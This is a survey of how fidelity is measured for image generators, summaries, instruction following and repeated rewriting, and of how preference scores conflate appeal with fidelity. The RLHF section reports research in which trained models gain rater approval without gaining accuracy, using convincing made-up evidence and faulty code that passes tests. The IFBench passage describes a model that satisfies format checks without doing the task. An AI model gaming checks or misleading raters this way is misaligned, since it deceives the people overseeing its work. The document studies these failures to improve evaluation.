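Agreement among question-based scores such as TIFA and DSG may not be strong evidence that an image shows what was asked for. *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) applied CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, which runs small programs that call detectors and VQA models, to real photographs and to pictures from four generators. TIFA, DSG and VPEval correlated moderately or strongly with one another, but only weakly with CLIPScore.

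Some of that agreement probably came from the set-up, because Ross and colleagues used the same question writer and the same VQA model for all three. But many evaluators do the same, and a mistake by the shared VQA model then affects every score.

Questions whose expected answer is nearly always "yes" create a further problem, because VQA models lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. When Ross and colleagues had a language model answer the questions without seeing any picture, the scores were only slightly lower than with a VQA model. Swapping in random pictures lowered the scores sharply, so the pictures do affect them. Still, a score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated picture would get. Evaluators can find that out by scoring each prompt against a picture made for another prompt.

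A second score adds more if it works differently from the first. In Ramos and colleagues' data, the whole-prompt question and the list of separate questions disagreed on 19% of the GenAI-Bench pairs. For those pairs, the combined score was right 60% of the time, a modest gain over 53% for the whole-prompt question and 47% for the list. A different vision-language model, or human ratings of a sample, would be an even better cross-check.

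### When a benchmark goes out of date

According to Kamath and colleagues, GenEval's results matched human judgment on 83% of the images in the original study, and developers of major generators used it for years afterward. The detector stayed the same while the generators changed, and its results came to agree less with human judgment. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift.

To measure it, they ran eight generators on GenEval's 553 prompts and had three people judge each picture. They asked about prompt match and picture quality separately so that raters would not mix the two. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, released before GenEval, the benchmark score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the benchmark score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%, because the detector rejected many pictures that people accepted.

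This changed the order of the systems as well as their scores. Of the four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art, human judges ranked Gemini first, ahead of Qwen-Image, Bagel and Flux.1-dev, but GenEval ranked it third. Once a language model had expanded the prompts, all four scored at least 94.8% with human judges, which leaves almost no room to tell good systems apart. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling generators as they produce an image, also shows pictures that GenEval rejected and GPT-5.5 accepted. Its developers had a reason to look for such cases, because their method had scored below two rivals on GenEval, but the cases are consistent with Kamath and colleagues' findings.

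Drift can seriously mislead an evaluator who is looking for crowding out. If a developer trains a generator for appeal, its pictures may come to look less like the photographs the detector learned from. The detector may then reject more correct pictures, and fidelity will seem to fall even if only the style has changed. An evaluator can guard against this by having people judge a sample from both the trained generator and its control.

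One reason to distrust GenEval is that its prompts are too simple. HiDream-O1-Image scores 0.90 on GenEval in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator. But on the longer and more varied prompts of Liang and colleagues, the reasoning judge gave the same model 6.11 out of 10, the lowest mark of all 18 configurations. The Boogu report gives GenEval results "for reference only" because they differ from human preference. That is a weaker objection, since a test of fidelity should differ from preference when people like a picture that ignores the prompt.

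Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a replacement. Its 800 prompts are made from templates, and each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. The combinations can be odd, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Human judges found that the best of the eight generators tested, all from 2025 or earlier, got 85.3% of the atoms right but got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts.

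Soft-TIFA, the benchmark's own score, rates a fully correct picture above a faulty one about 94.5% of the time when it uses the geometric mean, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. It is better at ranking pictures than at estimating how many are correct. For example, it gave Gemini 44.6%, but people judged only 31.0% of prompts fully correct.

When Ramos and colleagues tested both methods on GenAI-Bench, VQAScore did much better than Soft-TIFA, mostly because of the prompts. On basic prompts, Soft-TIFA scored 0.66 and VQAScore 0.69. On prompts that called for counting, comparison, negation or similar skills, Soft-TIFA fell to 0.36 and VQAScore only to 0.61. Ramos and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for Soft-TIFA, and a language model wrote its questions from free-form prompts. In GenEval 2, the same templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so the questions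 leave out no details, and the prompts contain no negation.

The newer scores can also drift from human judgment as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tried VQAScore with three vision-language models of different ages. With each model, the scores matched human judgments well for generators older than the model and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, possibly because it uses small questions, which are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures. Continually generating new prompts, as the benchmark *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) does, makes it harder to tune a system to the test, but the benchmark's developers accept that the automatic judge's faults remain.

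### Details nobody asked for

Many image systems now use a language model to expand the user's prompt, then generate the image from the longer version. This can improve fidelity. In human ratings collected by Kamath and colleagues, rewriting raised the share of GenEval 2 prompts that Flux.1-dev got fully right from 15.3% to 29.5%, but it made little difference for Gemini.

Rewriting also adds things the user never mentioned. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that improves prompts after looking at the failed pictures. When a request for "four brown monkeys" produced three, the model's rewrite restored the fourth but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. Between 59% and 74% of its revisions added an unrequested setting or lighting.

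Researchers disagree about how a score should treat such additions. Ba and colleagues reported in July 2025 that pictures made from embellished prompts get lower CLIPScores, and they blamed the metric for penalizing rich detail. The lower scores may instead reflect a real change, because adding a sunset nobody asked for moves the picture away from the request.

Both readings have some merit, but CLIPScore cannot distinguish between them, because its cosine can fall when the picture adds something to the prompt or when it leaves something out. A checklist written from the user's words separates the two cases. If the picture still meets every requirement, the extra detail has not reduced fidelity. For example, if the prompt asks for four monkeys without saying where they sit, a log is as faithful as bare ground. Additions become failures when they break a requirement, as the child on the sofa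 does. They can also add up to semantic drift when the same unrequested sunset appears in many pictures, even though each picture passes its checklist.

Li and colleagues show how quickly such a habit can spread. They told the prompt-rewriting model to add sunset light to every revision, then trained a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to draw from the user's original prompt as if it had seen the revision. Within five rounds, the share of its pictures with sunset light rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, while its GenEval 2 score either barely improved or fell. Their method, which trains only on the difference between a revision with the error and the same revision with the fix, kept sunsets below 4% and raised the GenEval 2 score. The researchers planted the sunset deliberately, and the training aimed to correct errors rather than to please anyone, but the result shows that a system can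 learn a correction without also learning an unrequested feature. Researchers can measure such a feature by asking a yes/no question about whether it appears and comparing the results with those of the original generator.

Text in images gives a cleaner measure because letters are easy to count. Liang and colleagues report recall, the share of the requested characters that appear in the image, and precision, the share of the characters in the image that the user requested. Prompt enhancement left ERNIE-Image-Turbo's recall at 0.86 but lowered its precision from 0.71 to 0.61. The model drew just as much of the requested text but added more that the user hadn't requested. A checklist that covers only whether the requested words appear would miss the additions.

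For the same reason, evaluators have to score every picture against the user's original words. Kamath and colleagues do this for all their methods, even when the generator receives a rewritten prompt. Suppose a system rewrites the request for two dogs as "two chestnut spaniels on a crimson velvet sofa, in golden evening light" and drops the ban on people. A picture with a child in it could then score 100% against the rewrite, although it fails one of the user's seven requirements and should score 86%. Even if the rewrite keeps the ban and adds six details, all of which the picture shows, the picture fails only one requirement in thirteen and scores 92%. A system could therefore raise its score by adding details the user didn't ask for and then showing them.

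### Choosing a score

No single score suits every prompt. The recommendations below assume that the same recent vision-language model scores every system in the comparison and that people check a sample.

| Kind of prompt | Score to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A few objects with colours and positions | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Questions must cover every detail |
| Exact numbers of objects | DEPICT or VQAScore | All scores are weaker here, so have people count a sample |
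| "No" or "without" | DEPICT or VQAScore | In a checklist, word the question so that "yes" is right |
| Who does what to whom | VQAScore | Separate questions can lose track of who is who |
| Long prompts with many details | Checklist plus a reasoning judge | CLIP cuts text off after 77 tokens, so avoid CLIPScore |
| Words to appear in the picture | Character precision and recall | Recall alone misses added text |
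| Prompts that the system rewrites | Any of the above, against the user's words | Count unrequested additions separately |
| Comparison with older published results | GenEval | Its detector rejects many correct pictures from newer generators |

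## Scoring whether a text keeps to its source and its instructions

Some text scorers measure how similar two texts are overall, and others check one detail at a time, much as image scorers do. They compare a summary with the text the user supplied, and they check output against instructions such as a word limit. When a text is rewritten repeatedly, changes too small to notice in one round can add up.

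### Comparing a summary with its source

Suppose a user asks for a summary of this report: "The trial lasted 12 weeks. The drug prevented migraines in some patients. It did not improve sleep. Nine patients reported nausea." A faithful summary might read: "Over 12 weeks, the drug prevented migraines in some patients. It did not improve sleep."

ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, usually a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order.

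BERTScore makes allowance for synonyms. It gives each word a vector that reflects its context, then matches each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference. For a summary S and a reference R,

precision = average, over the words w in S, of the highest cos(w, v) for any word v in R.

Recall does the same starting from the words in R, and the final score combines the two. Sentence embeddings use one vector for a whole sentence.

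An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The order of the texts matters because a source should imply its summary, which can't imply the details it leaves out.

In the question-answering method, one model picks out key phrases in the summary and writes questions that those phrases answer. Another model answers the questions from the source, and the score is the share of its answers that match the phrases.

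Claim-level scoring splits the summary into single statements and checks each one against the source, usually with an entailment model or a general language model:

claim support = supported claims / all claims in the summary.

The table gives word overlap and claim support scores for the faithful summary, three altered versions and a paraphrase. Word overlap here is ROUGE-1 precision, with the report as the reference. The last column assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

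| Summary | Words also in the report | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| The faithful summary | 14 of 15 (93%) | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with "52 weeks" | 13 of 15 (87%) | 2 of 3 |
| The same, without "not" | 13 of 14 (93%) | 2 of 3 |
| The same, without "some" | 13 of 14 (93%) | 2 of 3 |
| "Some people who took the drug had fewer migraines but slept no better." | 4 of 13 (31%) | 2 of 2 |

Word overlap doesn't distinguish the faithful summary from the one that reverses the finding on sleep, and it gives the accurate paraphrase by far the lowest score. BERTScore and sentence embeddings would give the paraphrase a fairer score, because "slept" and "sleep" have similar vectors. But they would probably score all three altered versions highly too, since almost every word is the same and "12" and "52" appear in the same kinds of sentence.

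Question answering should catch the wrong number, but it could miss the dropped "not". A model might turn "It did improve sleep" into the question "What did the drug improve?", with the answer "sleep". A second model answering from the report could also pick "sleep", so the false claim would pass.

An entailment model or a claim check is most likely to catch the errors in the number and the "not". The missing "some" is harder to catch, because "in patients" can mean some patients or patients in general. A separate question, such as "Does the summary apply the result to the same people as the source?", makes the checker look for that difference.

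### The evidence for entailment

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made an early case for entailment over similarity in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and a journalist's introductory sentence. Three annotators marked every span in a summary that the article did not support. Among the automatic scores, the rank correlation with these human judgments was 0.431 for entailment, 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.190 for BERTScore and only 0.044 for question answering.

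Maynez and colleagues suggest that errors in question answering compound from step to step. One of their examples is a garbled summary in which a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the answering model correctly found "coal" in the article.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to ROUGE and BERTScore, which compared each summary with the journalist's sentence rather than the article. The annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, so a system could lose points for leaving out a detail that was not in the article. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) cites later work in which similarity scores came closer to the other methods once researchers used the source as the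 reference.

Even 0.431 is only a moderate correlation. Newer entailment methods split a long source into segments and combine the results. Ye and colleagues report that this works better than giving the model the whole document at once, but they still consider any single score unreliable. To build training data, they had a model write two nearly identical summaries and kept the pair only if a similarity score and an entailment score preferred the same one. An evaluator can similarly save effort by having people read only the summaries on which two scores disagree.

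### How well current checkers do

Unsupported claims remain common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing supplied texts.

The main test of the checkers themselves is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets, each with a source document and a human label. It uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims even when one kind is much rarer:

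balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught).

*GauntletScore* describes a checker that combines three commercial models. In November 2026 it scored 79.5%, matching the best single model on the leaderboard, where guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they froze the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim.

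Two of the three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. A checker like that understates the difference between two systems. Suppose 6% of one system's claims are unsupported and 12% of another's. The checker would flag about 14% of the first system's claims and 18% of the second's, so a gap of six points would shrink to a little over three. This assumes the checker makes errors at the same rate on both systems, an assumption worth testing on a sample when one system writes more confidently.

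Splitting the text into smaller pieces helps with long sources. On news articles with summaries of several sentences, the combined checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its models alone caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of this to checking the summary sentence by sentence. But such a checker can become too strict. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported ones, while the single model accepted 88%.

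*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities among the errors that are still hard for checkers to detect reliably, along with reversed causes and reordered events. A rule in GauntletScore that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Comparing digits alone would, for example, reject "84 days" when the source has "12 weeks".

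A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the checker MiniCheck-7B at 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tested the same checker on 412 summaries, some by newer models such as GPT-5. MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy was 60.8%, and it caught only 26% of the unfaithful sentences. The best method, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages, caught 72%, and three quarters of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful.

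The human labels behind such benchmarks have errors too. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the human labels in four benchmarks follow that rule. They had five language models score each sentence, then took each model's lowest score and average score for each summary. If one of three sentences is unsupported, the lowest is 0 and the average is 0.67. The human labels matched the average better than the lowest with all five models on two benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two.

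Zhang and colleagues also reread a sample of summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. They found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five were unfaithful. A checker tuned to agree with people may therefore learn to pass an otherwise good summary that contains a single error. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting a label for each claim and reporting both the share of claims supported and the share of summaries with no unsupported claim.

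### When a claim needs outside knowledge

Some disagreement between annotators comes from claims that are true but not in the source. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary adds that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner gets the jacket, but another reader can't tell that from the article.

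Ding and colleagues use logic to separate these cases. Let D be the document, E be knowledge about the world, and s be a sentence in the summary. The notation D ⊨ s means that D implies s.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ not s |
| Needs outside knowledge | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it |

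A further label, "ambiguous", covers sentences whose possible readings would get different labels. How borderline cases are counted can change the results considerably. About 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries contradicted the source or were fabricated, and another 16% were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge. Counting all of these as failures would raise GPT-5's failure rate to about 22%.

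Maynez and colleagues would accept background knowledge if it is true and makes the summary better. The Masters victory fails the stricter standard of source faithfulness because it is not in the source. The stricter standard is safer for studying appeal, because a system might add colourful background to please readers. But an evaluator should report true additions separately from fabrications, since they mislead readers much less.

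### Why faithfulness needs a coverage score

A system could score perfectly on faithfulness by copying one sentence from the source. The migraine report supports the sentence "The trial lasted 12 weeks", but that sentence is useless as a summary. Maynez and colleagues warn that entailment scores are easy to game because a document always implies its own first sentence. They recommend combining entailment with a score such as ROUGE, which compares the summary with a reference summary.

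Claims offer a more direct measure. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that runs in the opposite direction from a faithfulness check. A model extracts factual claims from the source, then judges whether the summary supports each one:

coverage = source claims that the summary conveys / all claims extracted from the source.

The migraine report makes four claims. The faithful summary conveys three of them, for a coverage of 75%, and the copied sentence conveys one, for 25%. Neither mentions the nausea.

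The score depends on which model extracts the claims. In the same paper, GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and as many as 72 from a single one, while Gemma-27b averaged 14. A summary that conveys seven claims would score 50% against a list of 14 and 32% against a list of 22. The evaluator should therefore extract the claims once and use the same list for every system.

A summary has to leave things out, so a better list for measuring coverage contains only what the request calls for. If the user asked for the main result and the side effects, the nausea belongs on the list and the effect on sleep may not. It is also better to score coverage and faithfulness separately than to average them. A longer summary can raise coverage while adding unsupported claims, and an average would hide the drop in faithfulness.

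### Instructions that a program can check

A short program can check some instructions without judgment, by counting words or looking for a keyword. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe IFEval as the most popular test of this kind. Its prompts combine an ordinary task with up to three constraints from a set of 25 types, each with its own checking program. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some small ones.

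Pyatkin and colleagues argue that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, learning the test rather than the general skill. Some developers had built training data from that list. To test the general skill, the team built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They added the constraints to previously unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint sets exactly how many numbers the reply must contain, and another requires two statements for every question.

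GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Overfitting is a plausible reason, but Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so harder instructions may explain part of the drop.

Both benchmarks report a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks the reply without its first or last line and without certain formatting marks. Suppose a user wants a reply entirely in lower case, and the model writes "Sure, here you go!" above a lower-case text. The reply fails strict scoring because of the capital S but passes loose scoring.

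Loose scoring helps determine whether a model can meet the constraint at all. The strict score should be the main measure of fidelity, because the user receives the whole reply, including the opening line. If training for appeal lowers the strict score but not the loose one, the likely cause is added greetings, sign-offs or formatting.

As with a checklist, a reply can pass these checks without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt posed a math problem about the best price for potted flowers and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords. The model, which they had trained to satisfy such checks, kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price. As a second check, they asked GPT-4.1 to rate each reply against the prompt with the constraints removed.

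### Instructions that need a judge

A short program can't decide whether a message suits a grandmother, so FollowBench and InFoBench use language models to judge instructions of this kind. FollowBench covers situation, style and format, and adds constraints step by step to show where a model starts to fail. For example, a request for a birthday message might first add that the reader is a grandmother, then that the tone should be formal, then that the message shouldn't rhyme. InFoBench splits every instruction into its smallest parts and has the judge rate each part separately.

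These scores depend on the judge's accuracy. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 replies from 16 models. Some of the instructions depended on earlier turns or on a developer's standing instructions. For most constraints, two people independently marked whether each reply met them, and a third did spot checks.

The replies met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would be right about three quarters of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore looked separately at how well judges identify broken constraints. They used the F1 score,

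F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of reported violations that are real and R is the share of real violations that the judge reports. Both must be high for F1 to be high.

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 |

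Every judge did much worse on broken constraints than on met ones, and even people reached only 0.744. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since. The checklist method of Viswanathan and colleagues uses the Qwen model in the last row as its judge. They average many scores, which should help. But Wen and colleagues found only modest gains from taking a majority vote over several judgments from two other models, so repeated judging may not make up for a weak judge.

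Judges generally did better on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style and situation. They did worse as the number of constraints rose and when stronger models wrote the replies. The weaker judging of stronger models could affect a study of crowding out, since a judge may miss more violations in replies from the more polished of two systems.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether judges could rank several replies to one request. One reply counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. This rule avoids weighting the constraints, but it leaves out pairs in which each reply meets a constraint that the other does not. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation.

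Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.572 with a checklist and 0.513 without one. The best of the dedicated reward models, which score a reply as a whole, reached only 0.133. This result is especially relevant to appeal because all the replies to one request came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality. With few such differences left to reward, the reward models were poor at identifying which reply had followed the instructions.

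### Drift over repeated rewriting

Users often ask an assistant to revise the same text several times. To measure semantic drift, an evaluator has to compare every version with the original. If x₀ is the original and xₜ is the text after t rounds,

drift after t rounds = 1 − similarity(x₀, xₜ).

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a large loss. In the migraine report, "prevented migraines in some patients" could become "prevented migraines in patients", then "prevents migraines", then "stops migraines for good". Each change looks small, but the last version claims more than the trial could support. Likewise, if each round keeps 98% of the claims from the previous round, only 67% of the original claims survive twenty rounds.

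In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times, and compared every English version with the original. In one chain through Thai, Llama-3.1-8B started with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the story had changed to one in which a bus was fined, and by the hundredth, to one in which a small car received compensation after a collision with a rock. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly.

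A text that is paraphrased repeatedly can stop drifting from its source. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) compares successive paraphrases with the original and finds that, for most models, similarity drops at first and then mostly holds steady. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each paraphrase with the one before it and finds that some chains settle into a short cycle of near-identical texts. Comparing consecutive paraphrases can show whether a chain settles, but a settled chain can score almost perfectly on this comparison while repeating a mistake from the first round.

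*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit real documents and then reverse the edits. The documents came from 52 fields, such as accounting and music notation. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error. Each test chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the result with the original after every trip.

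| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

Scores after the first round trip predict later scores poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after twenty. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of its score on every round trip as on the first, it would have ended at about 56% instead of 71.5%. Laban and colleagues also found that about 80% of the damage came from a few round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. Averages don't show this, so an evaluator should look at individual chains as well as the average curve. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. The November 2024 version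 of GPT 4o scored 14.7%.

The choice of similarity score matters as much here as it does for summaries. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. General similarity scores, including those from a GPT 5.4 judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the field-specific scores.

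When a user simply asks for a livelier text, the evaluator can't undo the edit but can check each version against the claims in the original. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) gives a useful instruction for a model that checks polished research papers. The model should accept a change only if the claims keep the same strength and scope, with "no hedge or intensifier added, removed or changed", and the numbers and citations stay the same. The migraine report would fail this test in the first round, when the word "some" disappeared.

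## Measuring appeal separately from fidelity

A test of whether appeal costs fidelity needs two measures that can move in opposite directions. A preference score combines the two in one number. As a simplification, suppose that how much a rater prefers an output depends on its fidelity and on how attractive it would be to someone who hadn't seen the request:

preference = 0.7 × appeal + 0.3 × fidelity.

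If training raises appeal by two points and lowers fidelity by one, the preference score still rises by 1.1. It would rise just as much if appeal went up by about 1.6 points and fidelity didn't change. A developer who sees only this score can't tell the harmful change from the harmless one. In practice, nobody knows how much weight the score gives to appeal and fidelity either.

### What raters reward and what they miss

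Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to estimate such weights for text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some by language models and some by people. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten errors:

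- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- breaking a format or length instruction
- going off topic
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request, which the study calls inconsistency
- self-contradiction

Refusal, formatting, relevance and inconsistency all bear directly on fidelity. Inconsistency is closest to a failure of source faithfulness.

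Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the quality ratings from the errors. Six of the ten error types had some weight. Refusal had the most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, so the data can't show whether raters would have minded them.

A low weight could mean raters don't care about an error or don't notice it. A second experiment suggests they often don't notice. The team gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own careful checks of a sample. The table leaves out replies that refused the request.

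| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers / authors | Inconsistency, crowd workers / authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the authors, finding the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the authors found the most. The authors concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but the gaps are large.

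More assertive answers also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did answers in more complex language (0.53). It is unclear whether assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues rightly call this finding preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

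To check the raters, the study included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the text beside them more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced texts as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, which have nothing to do with the request. Their bad impression on one question had affected their answers to others. The people who marked errors also gave an overall rating, and their ratings followed the errors more closely than those of people who had rated quality alone. Asking the same person to mark errors and rate overall quality therefore changes the answers.

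### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training increases approval. Their main task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a question and two possible answers. A model chose an answer and argued for it. Raters saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned more for correct decisions.

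The team trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, against a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Raters' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. Correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

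The raters used their full three minutes in both cases, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In a programming version of the experiment, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

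In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause. They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. During training, the answering model saw only a passage shortened to 482 tokens. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

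Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages for both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the original decline may also have depended on the older model or other settings.

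In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the original team said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also pointed out that common training software cuts text too. Withholding the passage is a fair way to model some hurried raters, but their paper had presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF, so the critics have the better case on whether ordinary training produces this effect.

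Their objection is less damaging to the point about measurement. They did not repeat the human ratings, and the original raters did have the passage. Regardless of how the trained model came to argue as it did, those raters approved of it more often even though it was no more accurate. An evaluator using approval to measure fidelity would have reported an improvement.

### What text leaderboards measure

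The best-known public scores for assistants are also preference scores. In a chat arena, users submit a prompt, see replies from two models and choose the one they prefer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. AlpacaEval uses about 800 instructions and reports how often a language model judge prefers a model's reply to one from a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard does much the same with difficult prompts (originally 500) chosen from arena conversations.

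In all three, the judge sees the request but gives only one overall verdict. Wen and colleagues also point out that arena voters are often untrained and may spend only about a minute on a vote. Such voters can see that a reply is well organized much faster than they can check its claims.

Because judges tend to favour longer replies, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then estimates what the win rate would be if the replies were equally long. Style control in chat arenas and Arena-Hard works similarly, and also covers formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form,

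P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c × d),

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, d is the difference in style, c is the effect of style on the choice and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that s_A − s_B is 0.08 and that A's longer, more heavily formatted replies make c × d equal to 0.41. A's ordinary win rate is then 62%. Setting d to zero gives a controlled win rate of 52%, so most of A's lead came from style.

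These controls make a leaderboard harder to game, but the leaderboard still doesn't measure fidelity. They correct only for features that someone has chosen to count, and an assertive tone is not one of them. They can also treat a failure to follow the request as a matter of style, as when a user asks for fifty words and gets two hundred. An evaluator should therefore never adjust a fidelity score for length when the request sets a limit. A style control can also overcorrect, because some longer replies are better due to the content they add.

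### What image scores contain

LAION's aesthetic score predicts how highly people would rate an image. It takes only the image as input, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a dog. The score therefore can't measure fidelity, but it is helpful as a separate measure of appeal.

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models are preference reward models that take the prompt as well as the image and are built on existing image-and-text models. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often such models give the higher score to the image people preferred, averaged over four datasets. Guessing would be right half the time.

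| Score | Takes the prompt as input | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | no | not tested |
| ImageReward | yes | 65.3% |
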